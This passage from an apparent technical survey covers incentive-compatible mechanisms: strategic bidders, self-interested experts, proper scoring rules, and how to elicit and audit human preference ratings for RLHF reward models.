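The same approach can work for repeated sales, in which patient buyers have a reason to hide high values. Huang, Liu and Wang (2018), in *Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders*, study a seller who offers one item a day. Each day the seller sets a price, and one bidder arrives and buys the item at that price if she bids at least that much. If the seller always charges the price that would have earned the most from past bids, a patient bidder never needs to reveal her value. She bids exactly the price when she wants the item and very little when the price is too high, so the price may fall close to zero.

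Their algorithm makes large lies costly and keeps the benefits of such lies small. It uses only prices that are multiples of a small number α, and on a random fraction α of days it picks one of these prices at random. Suppose α = 0.1 and a bidder with a value of 0.8 bids 0.5. If the random price is 0.6 or 0.7, she misses a purchase that would have earned her 0.2 or 0.1. This lowers her expected profit by about 0.003. In general, a bid more than 2α away from the bidder's value lowers her expected profit by at least α³/2.

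On other days, the algorithm adds noise to each price's past revenue and charges the price with the highest result. A bid then changes the bidder's expected future profit by at most about 2ετ, where τ is the largest number of days on which any bidder appears. If ε = α³/(4τ), the future gain can't exceed the cost, so every bid is within 2α of the bidder's value. Like Frongillo and colleagues' result, this limits the size of the lie and not just the gain from it.

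Ordinary differential privacy is not enough for this proof because it compares data sets that differ in one entry. If a bidder changes today's bid, later prices change and later bidders respond, so many entries differ. Huang and colleagues solve this with a method that keeps noisy totals for blocks of days. To add up the first 14 days, for example, it combines the totals for days 1–8, 9–12 and 13–14. These totals are private, and today's bid affects later prices and bids only through them, so later reactions cannot reveal more about the bid or amplify its effect beyond what the totals already allow. The blocks also keep the noise small, because over a million days each bid enters only about 20 of them. The argument requires that bidders see only their own bids and results.

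The seller's regret is at most of order αT if T is at least of order τ/α⁴, ignoring logarithms, so the bound depends heavily on how often bidders return. Over a million days, α is about 0.03 if nobody returns, 0.1 if a bidder may appear 100 times, and 0.32 if she may appear 10,000 times. The last figure is useless if values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, because the best price then earns only 0.25 per day. If bidders discount the future by a factor γ each time they appear, 1/(1 − γ) replaces τ, so a bidder with γ = 0.99 is as hard to learn from as one who appears 100 times. It is still impossible to learn from a fully patient bidder who appears every day.

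When several bidders compete on the same day, one person's bid can affect whether others win, and so what they bid later. The algorithm must therefore also hide each bid from the other bidders' results. With n bidders a day, this requires at least about √n/α³ copies of the item. For α = 0.1, that is fewer copies than bidders only if more than a million people bid every day.

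## What if an expert cares about the decision and not its reputation?

Most of the guarantees so far assume that experts value weight for its own sake, but some experts want it only to influence a result. A polling firm that works for a candidate may want the polling average to show that candidate ahead, even if this lowers the firm's rating. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a hiring committee member who misstates the odds that one candidate will take a job elsewhere, so that the committee makes its first offer to someone else.

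WSU does not stop such an expert from misreporting. Under WSU, an honest report maximises an expert's expected weight in the next round. But when the algorithm averages the reports, an expert who wants a higher forecast in the current round can get one by reporting a higher number.

### How large the lie gets

The following model is an original calculation, not a published result. An expert with selection probability π and belief b reports b + δ to WSU under the quadratic loss, and the algorithm predicts the weighted average of the reports. The lie has two effects:

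- It raises the forecast by πδ.
- It raises the expert's expected loss by δ², which lowers its expected selection probability in the next round by ηπ(1 − π)δ².

Let λ be what the expert would gain if the forecast rose from 0 to 1, and κ what it would gain if its next selection probability rose from 0 to 1. The lie is then worth λπδ − κηπ(1 − π)δ², which is largest at

δ = λ / (2κη(1 − π)).

If this would take the report above 1, the expert reports 1. Some lie always benefits the expert, because the gain is proportional to δ and the harm is proportional to δ². An expert with 1% of the weight lies by almost as much as one with 10%, because a small weight reduces both the gain and the harm.

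The learning rate η is in the denominator, so the small rates that keep regret low also reduce the weight an expert loses by lying. Suppose there are ten experts with equal weights, and λ is 1% of κ. An expert would give up 0.01 percentage points of weight to raise the forecast by one percentage point.

| Rounds | η | WSU's regret bound per round | Best lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.048 | 0.096 | 0.12 |
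| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | 0.0048 | 0.0096 | report 1, whatever the belief |

One such expert does limited harm. In the run of 1,000 rounds, its lie of 0.12 moves the forecast by 0.012. But if all ten experts want a higher forecast, the forecast moves by the full 0.12, and no expert loses weight on average, because WSU compares each expert's loss with the others'. Ordinary regret doesn't reveal the problem either, but belief regret rises by about 0.013 per round if the experts share a belief. Experts with opposite interests do much less damage, because their lies partly cancel.

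### Saving influence for later

The value of weight, κ, depends partly on what the expert can do with it later. Suppose an expert cares only about the last of 1,000 events. Until then, it does best to forecast almost honestly and build up its weight. If it starts with 10% of the weight and its expected quadratic loss is 0.05 lower per round than the other experts', it will have about 55% by the last round. If it then believes the probability is 0.3 but reports 1, it raises the algorithm's forecast by about 0.39, and there is no later round in which the algorithm can reduce the expert's weight.

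An expert who cares equally about every round uses up its influence gradually. Suppose it always believes 0.5, the other nine experts honestly report 0.5, and it wants the forecast to be as high as possible in all 1,000 rounds. Its best plan is to report about 0.61 at first, exaggerate more as the end approaches, and report 1 in roughly the last 60 rounds. By the end, its expected weight has fallen from 10% to about 1%. This plan raises the forecast by an average of about 0.01 per round, more than twice as much as always reporting 1, which would use up most of the expert's weight within a few hundred rounds.

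The operator can prevent the extreme lies at the end by hiding from experts when the run will stop. If every round has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the last, the expert always expects about 1,000 more rounds, and its best lie is 0.15 in every round. If the chance is one in a million and the operator lowers η to match, the best lie falls to about 0.03. Each lie loses the expert less weight when η is smaller, but the expert has much more future influence to lose. Long runs restrain an expert who cares about every round, but not one who cares about a single event or who values weight the same however long the run is.

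### Deducting the stake

Boutilier proposes paying experts for accuracy and deducting whatever they gain from the decision. In his example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain before choosing between the town park and a banquet hall for a ceremony. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback.

Suppose the mayor books the hall if the reported chance of rain is above 0.4, and the forecaster gets a $50 kickback when he does. The mayor pays her $100 × (1 − quadratic loss). If she believes the chance is 0.3, reporting just over 0.4 lowers her expected pay by about $1 but earns her the $50 kickback. The mayor can remove this incentive by deducting $50 from her pay whenever he books the hall. The deduction cancels the kickback, so only the proper score matters to her.

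Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal is a proper score minus the expert's exact benefit from the decision. The mayor doesn't have to announce his threshold in advance, because he can promise to deduct the kickback for whatever decision he makes. The forecaster only needs to be able to check the decision afterwards.

The score also has to be large enough to make forecasting worthwhile. If the mayor paid $60 × (1 − quadratic loss), a forecaster who believed the probability was 0.5 would expect a score of $45 and a deduction of $50, so she would lose money. One who believed it was 0.3 would expect a score of $47.40, but she would do better to say nothing if she thought the mayor would book the hall without her advice. To rule out both cases, the expected score must always be at least as high as what her favourite decision is worth to her. The remedy is therefore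 expensive when the expert's stake is large compared with the decision maker's.

A harder problem is that the mayor must know the size of the kickback. If it is $60 and he deducts $50, the forecaster still gains $10 when he books the hall. She will exaggerate her forecast by up to 0.32 to get above the threshold, because a lie that size costs her $100 × 0.32², or about $10, in expectation. Boutilier's general bound on the size of the lie grows with the square root of the uncertainty about the stake, so cutting that uncertainty to a quarter only halves the bound.

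A lie harms the mayor only if it changes the decision, and near the threshold the harm is small because the two options are almost equally good. Boutilier therefore recommends concentrating the penalty for lying near the threshold. For example, the mayor could attach a bet to every report above 0.4 that pays the forecaster $60 if it rains and costs her $40 if it doesn't. The bet is fair to someone who believes 0.4, but someone who believes 0.3 loses $10 on average. An undeducted $10 can then tempt only a forecaster whose belief is within about 0.09 of the threshold.

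An algorithm that averages reports has no threshold, so every lie moves the result a little. Boutilier suggests that a decision maker could restore exact honesty by choosing at random, with probabilities that change smoothly with the report, but it would then sometimes act against the forecast. He leaves the full analysis to later work. The WSU model gives a reason to doubt that this works if the operator doesn't know the stake exactly, because some small lie benefits the expert whenever any gain from lying is left over.

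The remedy also becomes expensive with many experts. Boutilier considers a market in which experts revise a shared forecast one after another. Normally, each expert pays the score owed to the previous one, so the organiser pays only the last. If the experts care about the decision, the organiser generally has to pay a subsidy proportional to the number of experts, even when they all want the same thing.

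### When the score creates the stake

An expert with no stake in the decision can acquire one if its score depends on which action the decision maker takes. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) studies an adviser who recommends an action and predicts its result. If the decision maker rewards him for accuracy, he should recommend the most predictable action. Suppose the best action has four equally likely outcomes and another action always has the same bad outcome. Under the paper's version of the quadratic score, an honest prediction gets an average score of 0.25 for the best action and 1 for the bad one.

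Conditional prediction markets have a similar problem. Traders bet on what will happen under each action, the decision maker takes the action with the best price, and the market refunds all bets on the others. Oesterheld and Conitzer credit Othman and Sandholm with first pointing out the incentive problems in 2010. Suppose the market gives action A a 0.5 chance of success and action B a 0.85 chance, and a trader knows that A's chance is 0.8. If she raises A's price to 0.8, the decision maker still takes B and the market refunds her bets. If she also pushes B's price below 0.8, the decision maker takes A, the worse action, and she expects to profit from her bets on A while the market refunds her bets on B.

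Chen, Kash and colleagues found a solution, also described by Oesterheld and Conitzer, in which the decision maker takes every action with some positive probability and divides the expert's score by the probability of the action taken. EXP3 corrects for unseen losses in the same way. The scores are right on average, so the expert does best to be honest about every action. However, the scores become very large when an unlikely action is taken, and the decision maker must sometimes take an action that looks worse. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) simulates agents with private information who learn under scoring rules for decisions. These agents are honest because of their scores, so the approach does not address experts who have an outside stake in the decision.

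Competition between experts is another possible remedy. Hudson argues in *Joint Scoring Rules* that zero-sum competition removes an expert's incentive to influence the action. If two experts have the same beliefs and each receives its own score minus the other's, each expects zero under every action, so neither gains by steering the decision maker toward a predictable one. WSU is also zero-sum, because its weights always add up to 1. With a simple difference in scores, though, an expert who knows more than its rival about one action would still gain if the decision maker took it.

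Oesterheld and Conitzer's own solution is to give or sell the expert shares in the decision maker's project. In one of their simplest rules, the expert recommends an action and reports the amount m that it will earn. The expert then buys m shares for a total of m²/2, and each share pays whatever the project earns. If the expert expects action A to earn 3 and action B to earn 2, recommending A and reporting 3 gives an expected profit of 3 × 3 − 4.5 = 4.5. Reporting 2 for A would give 4, and recommending B would give at most 2.

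Shares can also limit the effect of an outside stake when the decision maker knows only the most it could be worth. Suppose an adviser has 1% of the project and would receive a kickback of at most $50 if the decision maker chose the hall. He will recommend the hall against his better judgment only if he expects the mistake to cost the project less than $5,000. A 10% share would reduce that to $500.

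The method has drawbacks. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a rule that strictly rewards honest recommendations can't also strictly reward honesty about anything in the prediction beyond its expected value, such as the chance of a particular outcome. When there are several experts who could each know anything relevant, the decision maker can't let any of them profit from the project's failure, so she can't allow them to bet against it. She must also pay some experts whose information turns out to be useless to her. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest basing each expert's reward on how much its information is worth before anyone sees it.

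### Forecasters who can cause the outcome

An expert may also be able to change the outcome after forecasting it. Suppose a company pays a programmer $100 × (1 − quadratic loss) for a forecast of whether her project will be late. If she thinks the probability is 0.7 and reports that, she expects to earn $79. If she reports 1 and then delays the project, she earns $100.

*Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) characterises the proper scoring rules that avoid this problem. For example, the company could pay the programmer an extra $100 if the project is on time, whatever she forecast. She would then never earn more if the project were late, and her best forecast would stay the same. However, every expert who could delay the project needs such a bonus. The paper shows that in the worst case, a safe mechanism for n experts costs the organiser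 on the order of n times as much as one without this protection.

WSU cannot provide this protection through weights, because it uses only differences between losses and a bonus given to every expert cancels out. An expert who reports 0.7 when everyone else reports 0.5 gains weight if the event happens, so an expert who can cause the event has a reason to. The operator would have to pay the bonuses in money.

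### Medians and means

Rewarding experts for the accuracy of an averaged forecast creates another incentive to lie. Suppose an expert with 10% of the weight believes the probability is 0.7 and the others report 0.5. If the expert reports honestly, the forecast is 0.52. If it reports 1, the forecast is 0.55, which it thinks is more accurate, so it exaggerates.

The same issue arises when people supply data to a learning algorithm and want the result to suit them. Roughgarden and Schrijvers cite a 2010 paper by Dekel and co-authors on regression (fitting a function to data), in which each participant has a private data set and wants the fitted function to have a low loss on it.

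The simplest case is fitting a single number. Suppose three hospitals have typical treatment times of 40, 50 and 60 minutes, and each wants the common estimate to be close to its own. Minimising squared error gives the mean, 50, which the third hospital can raise to 60 by reporting 90. Minimising absolute error gives the median, which is also 50 but stays there if the third hospital reports 90. Reporting below 50 would move the median further from 60. The first hospital likewise can't pull the median towards 40, and the middle hospital already has its preferred estimate, so no hospital gains by lying.

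This argument works when each participant supplies one number, but it can fail when they supply several. Suppose participant A has the values 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, and B has 0, 0 and 0. The median of all eight is 0, which gives A a total absolute error of 3. If A reports five 1s, the median becomes 1 and A's error on its true values falls to 2. The algorithm can remove this incentive to lie by replacing each value with its owner's median before taking the overall median. A then gets an estimate of 1 without lying, but the total error over all eight true values rises from 3 to 5.

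A median protects against manipulation by experts who want the forecast to be close to what they believe, but it gives less protection against an expert who wants the forecast to be as high as possible. Suppose three experts with equal weights believe 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, and the first reports 1. The median rises from 0.5 to 0.6, while the mean rises from 0.47 to 0.70. The median rises less because the first expert can move it only as far as the next report.

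An operator who switches to the weighted median to resist interested experts also can no longer rely on WSU's proof that regret per round goes to zero. Unlike the weighted average, the median can have almost twice the experts' average quadratic loss. For example, if slightly more than half the weight is on experts who report 1, the rest is on experts who report 0, and the event does not happen, the median loses 1 while the experts lose about 0.5 on average.

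## Should raters give a choice or a probability?

The truthful algorithms described so far need experts to report probabilities, but a human rater in RLHF usually just picks the better of two answers. Suppose developers could later learn which answer was better and score the raters accordingly, though RLHF normally has no such check. A rater's belief is the probability they assign to answer A being better. Picking A amounts to reporting 1, and picking B to reporting 0.

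### What a choice reveals

Under the quadratic loss, a rater does best by reporting the available number nearest to her belief, because her expected loss grows with the distance between the two. If she can only report 0 or 1 and gives A a probability of 0.7, she does best by picking A, with an expected loss of 0.3 instead of 0.7. Under any proper loss that treats the two outcomes alike, raters likewise do best by picking the side they think more likely, so it is easy to get them to report that side honestly. WSU needs no change, because a rater's next selection probability still falls linearly with the loss.

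A choice doesn't show how strong the rater's belief is. Bickel (2010), in *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education*, describes the same problem in multiple-choice exams. A student who gives the right answer a probability of 0.85 and one who gives it 0.51 both tick it and get the same mark. A student at 0.49 knows almost as much as the one at 0.51, but ticks a different answer and gets a much lower mark.

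Asking raters for a choice can reverse a panel's verdict. Suppose three raters believe that A is better with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 1. Their average belief is 0.66, which favours A, but their honest choices are B, B and A, so the majority picks B. If 0.66 is the right probability, an algorithm that predicts A's share of the votes, 1/3, has an expected quadratic loss 0.11 higher than one that predicts 0.66, and an algorithm that follows the majority and predicts 0 has a loss 0.44 higher than one that predicts 0.66. A larger panel doesn't help, because 300 raters with beliefs in the same proportions would vote 200 to 100 for B.

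The average is not always the best way to combine beliefs. If the third rater is certain because she looked up a fact the others could only guess at, the right probability is close to 1. But the majority vote is even further from 1 than the average is.

Weights only partly correct this. If the third rater is usually right, WSU will gradually give her more influence. But a rater has the same weight on every question in a round, so the weight cannot reflect that she is sure about one answer and guessing about the next.

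WSU's regret bound still holds when raters report choices, but it then compares WSU with the best rater's choices, not the best rater's beliefs. A well-calibrated rater whose belief is 0.5 in every round loses 0.25 per round by reporting 0.5, and an average of 0.5 per round by choosing 0 or 1. That difference does not shrink as the run gets longer.

### How Bradley–Terry models recover strength

Reward models learn something about the strength of preferences from choices, because raters do not all choose alike. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives assumptions under which this works. Each answer has a fixed true score. Each rater adds a personal bias to each answer's score and picks the answer with the higher total. If the difference between a rater's two biases follows a logistic (bell-shaped) distribution, the share of raters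 who pick answer A over answer B follows the Bradley–Terry formula. The reward model can then infer the gap between the two scores from that share.

The model therefore measures the gap between two answers relative to how much raters disagree. Suppose A's score is one point higher. If raters' biases were a quarter as large, A's share of the votes would rise from 73% to 98%, and the reward model would learn a gap of four points from the same two answers. If raters didn't vary, their votes would show which answer they prefer but not how strongly. Suppose every rater gives a probability of 0.51 that A is better in one pair and 0.99 in another. If they always pick the likelier side, A wins every vote in both pairs, so the votes don't distinguish the pairs. The Bradley–Terry model fits a unanimous vote best with an infinite gap, so only limits on training keep the scores finite.

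Variation in beliefs does not solve the problem if each rater still picks the likelier side, because the share of votes then depends only on how many raters are above 0.5, not on how far each is from it. If three raters give A probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 1, their votes put A's score 0.69 below B's, whereas their average belief of 0.66 would put it 0.66 above.

Real raters are less consistent than this. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat 75 comparisons after three days, without showing them their earlier choices, and they picked the same answer 68% of the time. Ignoring ties, we would expect that rate if each person had an 80% chance of picking their usual favourite each time. Sun and colleagues note that the Bradley–Terry formula can also come from this kind of randomness. The randomness helps a reward model only if people are less consistent when the two answers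 are close in quality.

There is some evidence that raters' inconsistency is not just noise around a true preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two RLHF datasets and found that inconsistency was systematic and biased in one direction. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. If their inconsistency were only noise, removing them should have reversed few verdicts except the close ones.

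Developers also rarely ask several people about the same pair. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks language models by users' votes. Its users compared 130 models more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 matches per model. A reward model typically scores N answers from about N/2 comparisons, each answer appearing once. It can estimate an answer's strength only by combining evidence from pairs it treats as similar, so raters' disagreements about one pair affect its scores for others.

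Whether the lost strength matters depends on how developers use the scores. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly, since any scores in the right order identify the best answer. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) argue that strength is essential when the result of an action is uncertain. Suppose one way of answering medical questions is 1 point better than another nine times in ten and 20 points worse otherwise. It wins 90% of comparisons but is 1.1 points worse on average. A reward model that could predict which questions go badly would need only the ranking, but one that could not would score the worse method higher.

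### How many choices replace a probability

Yes/no answers can recover the average belief if each rater is asked about a random threshold between 0 and 1. One rater might have to say whether the chance that A is better is above 0.3, and the next whether it is above 0.8. Someone who believes 0.49 says yes 49% of the time, so on average the share of yes answers equals the raters' average belief. *Strategyproof Mean Estimation from Multiple-Choice Questions* (Kahng, Kehne and Procaccia, 2020) motivates this method with a university that wants to know how many applicants will accept its offers, when applicants find it hard to state an exact probability.

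The developers can make honest answers optimal by turning the threshold into a bet. For a threshold of 0.3, the bet pays $0.70 if A is better and costs $0.30 if it is not. A rater with belief b expects to gain b − 0.3, so she should accept exactly when her belief is above 0.3. Reporting a probability of 0.49 under the quadratic loss is equivalent to accepting every such bet with a threshold below 0.49 and refusing the rest, so one probability answers all the yes/no questions.

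The same method works with more than two answer options. The options divide the probability scale into intervals, and each rater gets a randomly shifted set of boundaries. With k options and n raters, the estimated average has a standard error of at most 1/(2(k − 1)√n) relative to the average of the same raters' exact probabilities. Going from two options to five therefore cuts the number of raters needed for a given error by a factor of up to 16.

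When raters report exact probabilities, their average also has some error if the panel is a sample of a larger population. Suppose two-thirds of the population believe 0.49 and one-third believe 1, so the average belief is 0.66. The table below, calculated for this report, shows how many randomly chosen raters are enough to estimate that average with a standard error of 0.05.

| Report | Raters needed |
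|---|---|
| Pick the likelier answer | no number is enough, because the average tends to 0.33 |
| Yes or no, random threshold | 90 |
| Three options, random boundaries | at most 49 |
| Five options, random boundaries | at most 30 |
| Exact probability | 24 |

A five-point scale thus gives most of the benefit of a probability. Careless probability reports would still be useful if their errors were random. If each report were typically off by 0.2, 40 raters would be enough. Errors in a common direction are worse, because adding raters doesn't remove them.

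These figures are for a single pair of answers, and a developer who wants a reward model may do better to collect one choice on each of many pairs. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its language model, gives the diversity of prompts as the main reason for using binary comparisons, of which Meta collected over a million. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) tested a similar trade-off on autoraters, which are language models that judge other models' answers. An autorater trained on probabilities for 5,000 prompts, each based on ten annotations, did better than an untrained model but worse than autoraters trained on a larger set of binary labels. This supports variety over precision, but the datasets differed in both format and size, so the result does not show what would happen if the same raters gave probabilities on the larger set.

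### Which questions reward an honest answer

Raters could be asked many questions that fall between a choice and a probability, but for some of them no payment rule makes honesty optimal. *Eliciting truthful answers to multiple-choice questions* (Lambert and Shoham, 2009) studies a respondent who must select exactly one answer about a future event and is paid according to the answer and the outcome. It gives necessary and sufficient conditions for such a rule to exist. For an event with two outcomes, Kahng and colleagues explain that each answer must cover a single interval of probabilities.

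Suppose a rater reports only whether she is "sure" or "unsure" which of two answers, A or B, is better. She should report "sure" if her probability that A is better is near 0 or near 1, and "unsure" if it is in between. But the expected payment for each report is linear in that probability. If "sure" pays at least as much as "unsure" in expectation at 0.1 and at 0.9, it also does at 0.5. So no payment rule can make raters at all three probabilities strictly prefer the honest report. Asking for her choice as well as her confidence solves this problem, because "surely A", "probably A", "probably B" and "surely B" each cover a single interval of probabilities.

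A tie option also works, since it covers the middle interval of probabilities. For example, the developers could pay $1 for picking the better answer, nothing for picking the worse one, and $0.70 for declaring a tie. A rater who thinks A is better with probability 0.6 expects $0.60 from picking A, so they declare a tie, while a rater at 0.8 picks A. The tie payment sets the width of the middle interval, which here runs from 0.3 to 0.7. Raters at 0.49, 0.49 and 1 then answer tie, tie and A, so the majority no longer picks B.

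For a five-point scale, developers can use the quadratic loss with the answers standing for 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Each rater then picks the answer nearest to their belief, which is never off by more than 0.125. The three raters would give 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which average 0.67. WSU is also truthful with this scale, because the scale only limits which reports a rater can make.

When there are more than two outcomes, the intervals become regions with flat boundaries that must fit together in a pattern called a power diagram. *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation* (Borgwardt and Frongillo, 2017) gives an efficient way to check whether a proposed set of answers has this pattern. Paying a forecaster a fixed amount for correctly naming tomorrow's weather as sun, rain or snow passes the test, but reveals only which of the three she thinks most likely. *Approval Voting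 and Incentives in Crowdsourcing* (2015) instead proposes asking workers to tick every option that could be correct. This shows which options a worker has ruled out and helps identify what makes a question difficult. With only two answers, it amounts to a choice with a tie option, and a careful worker who rules nothing out will always tick both.

### What preference datasets collect

According to Lambert, in the most widely used format, raters already use a scale to say which answer they prefer and by how much. A five-point scale has a tie in the middle, while the eight-point scale in some early work has no tie, so raters had to choose one answer. Developers usually discard the information about strength by reducing the result to a binary label before training the reward model.

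*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compared answers that used a person's stored history with answers that did not, on a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Of the 821 judgments that passed its quality checks, 148 (18%) were ties. In the repeated comparisons, people preferred the same answer 74% of the time if they had first called it much better, and 59% if they had called it slightly better. The study therefore trained and tested its reward model on only 291 clear preferences. The gap between 74% and 59% is in the expected direction, but it could be due to chance because the percentages come from only 46 and 29 comparisons.

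Kaufmann and colleagues tested directly whether preference strength improves a reward model. Their method, ResponseRank, sorts comparisons by some sign of strength and trains the model to give larger score gaps to stronger preferences. It sorts only within groups, such as the comparisons made by one annotator, because one person's "clear" preference may be another's "slight" one. They used MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations per comparison from a pool of 227 crowdworkers, and evaluated the reward models on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark.

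| Sign of strength | Gain over Bradley–Terry on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| Agreement among the four annotators | 3.0 percentage points |
| Annotator's own label, "slight" or "clear" | 0.6 points, not statistically significant |
| Time taken to answer | none; the method did poorly |

Agreement among raters was more useful than how strong raters said their own preferences were. That fits the Bradley–Terry account, in which strength appears as variation between people. Kaufmann and colleagues also suggest that stated strength did poorly because annotators' labels are noisy and the method can only use groups that contain both labels. The version that used agreement matched the Bradley–Terry model's final score with about 30% fewer comparisons, but it needs several annotators per comparison, so this is not a 30% saving in labour.

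Asking raters for more detail may add little time, since most of the work is probably reading and comparing the answers. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two answers and 455 seconds, or 9% more, when they also marked specific passages. The questions were deliberately difficult and the answers long. With much easier material, the 21 evaluators in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) averaged just under a minute per categorical judgment. If asking for a probability also added 9% to the 419 seconds, the 24 exact reports in the earlier example would take about 3 hours, against 10.5 hours for the 90 yes/no answers.

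None of these experiments asked raters for a probability, so they don't show how well calibrated such reports would be. The weak result for stated strength is one reason to doubt their calibration. Another is the finding by Ghafouri and colleagues that removing the most inconsistent annotators moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Ratings on such a scale may reflect differences in how people use it as well as in what they think.

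### When a finer scale makes things worse

A rater who gives a probability can also exaggerate it. Suppose ten raters judge a pair of answers and the developers train towards A if the average report is above 0.5. Seven raters believe 0.4 and three believe 0.6. If everyone is honest, the average is 0.46 and B wins. If the three who favour A report 1, the average rises to 0.58 and A wins. With a simple vote, B wins seven to three, and the three can't change the result. A choice makes everyone exaggerate to the same degree, so nobody gains influence by exaggerating more than the others.

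Voting theory has the same problem with range voting, in which voters give each option a score and the option with the highest total wins. Range voting would choose the best option for the group if voters were honest, but it does not make honesty their best strategy (Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen, 2013, *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*). The paper's truthful alternative uses only each voter's ranking and some randomness. For m options, it guarantees a share of the best possible total of order m^(−3/4), which is about an eighth for 16 options, ignoring constants. Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues (2016) prove that any truthful voting rule without payments that meets a continuity condition must use only voters' rankings, even if voters also report how strong their preferences are. These results concern voters who care about which option wins. A rater who cares only about a good record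 has no stake in which option wins, and a proper score can reward her for stating her true strength of belief.

Scoring does not fully protect against raters who care about the result. In the earlier model of an interested expert under WSU, the expert's best lie over 10,000 rounds was to add 0.37 to the probability. A developer who collects probabilities and applies a score this weak makes exaggeration possible but does little to discourage it.

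Restricting raters to a choice does not remove the motive to misreport either. If the same expert can report only 0 or 1, it picks A whenever its belief is above about 0.13. The forced choice stops a rater who already favours A from exaggerating her preference, but a rater with a strong enough interest will still pick the answer she thinks is worse.

Developers can therefore collect graded answers in either case. If they can score the reports strictly enough, a five-point scale gives them most of the information in a probability. If they can't, they can reduce each answer to a choice before training, which removes the reward for exaggerating. This won't change how raters answer unless they know that only which response they prefer will count.

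## How can raters be scored when no outcome is ever revealed?

Every algorithm described so far changes the weights after an outcome appears. When a rater prefers answer A to answer B, no outcome follows, so a developer who wants to give better raters more weight has to score them against something else, most obviously a trusted auditor's judgment or other raters' judgments.

### Audits by a trusted judge

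When an auditor can judge any pair of answers but has time for only a few, learning theorists call the problem label-efficient prediction. The algorithm sees an outcome only if it asks for one, and it can ask at most m times in T rounds. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction*, credit the problem to Helmbold and Panizza and prove upper and lower bounds on regret that match up to constant factors.

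The basic method flips a biased coin in each round. With probability ε = m/T, the algorithm asks for an audit, divides every expert's loss by ε and makes the usual Hedge update. Otherwise it leaves the weights alone. Dividing by ε makes the recorded losses right on average, as in EXP3. The textbook *Prediction Learning and Games* shows that the expected regret is at most

T × √(2 ln K / m).

With 50 raters, 100,000 rounds and 2,000 audits, the bound is about 6,300, or 0.063 per round. If an outcome were revealed in every round, it would be about 880, or 0.009 per round. For a fixed number of audits, the bound per round doesn't depend on the length of the run, so 2,000 audits also give 0.063 over a million rounds. Halving it takes four times as many audits. At seven minutes per audit, about what annotators needed for the difficult comparisons in the experiment on marked passages, 2,000 audits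 take more than 230 hours.

The actual regret may be much lower than the bound of 0.063. The textbook proves that no method can guarantee less than 0.14/√m per round with two experts, which is only 0.003 for 2,000 audits. But the 0.063 bound applies to the average over the coin flips, and an operator gets only one run. For a single run, the textbook guarantees with 95% probability only that regret is at most about 0.47 per round, which is nearly useless.

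The bound also assumes that all 50 raters judge every pair. If only one rater judges each pair, the algorithm has to estimate the other raters' losses too, and combining the audit bound with EXP3's gives a bound of about 0.44 per round. The operator could instead send each audited pair to all 50 raters and every other pair to one. That would raise the number of judgments from 100,000 to 198,000, and about half the pairs each rater saw would be audited.

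Audits are more useful if the operator runs them before acting on the raters' judgments. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) studies queries that reveal which expert is best in a round before the algorithm chooses one. In those rounds the algorithm can beat any fixed expert, which offsets some of its regret in other rounds. For 50 experts and 100,000 rounds, 10,000 such queries lower the regret bound to about 780, compared with 2,800 for the same number of ordinary audits. With only 2,000 queries, the bound is no better than for ordinary audits.

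### Do audits keep raters honest?

Label-efficient prediction uses Hedge, which is not truthful. An operator could use WSU instead, with this update in audited rounds and no change in the others:

new weight = old weight × (1 − (η/ε) × relative loss).

The claim that this scheme is truthful is inferred from WSU's properties and is not a published result. If a rater cannot tell whether the auditor will check a pair, and her report does not affect the chance of an audit, then her expected new weight is the same as under ordinary WSU with learning rate η. With a proper loss, she therefore does best by reporting the probability she assigns to the auditor preferring A. WSU's regret proof also carries over and gives a bound of 2T√(ln K / m), or 0.088 per round in the example.

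The incentive is weaker than it would be with an outcome in every round, because the best η is smaller by a factor of √(T/m), about 7 here. In the earlier model of an expert who wants to move the forecast, the best lie is inversely proportional to η, so it would be about seven times as large.

Audits also have to be unpredictable. If raters recognise the audited pairs, perhaps because the operator reuses them, they can judge those carefully and report whatever they like on the rest. Their weights would then reflect only their reports on the audited pairs.

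An operator might prefer to audit only the pairs that seem informative. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, by Castro, Hellström and van Erven, gives algorithms that choose when to ask for an outcome. In easy cases these need about √T outcomes over T rounds, or roughly 300 in 100,000, but in the worst case the number grows in proportion to T.

If the operator uses the reports to decide which rounds to audit, a rater can gain by lying. Suppose the other raters all report 0.5, and the operator audits 2% of rounds, or 10% if someone's report is more than 0.2 away from the rest. A rater who believes 0.65 expects her quadratic loss per audit to be 0.0225 lower than the others' if she is honest, and 0.0189 lower if she reports 0.71. But the lie makes an audit five times as likely, so she can expect to gain about four times as much weight. The operator can remove this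 incentive by dividing each loss by that round's audit probability, as long as no report makes that probability zero.

### Scoring raters against each other

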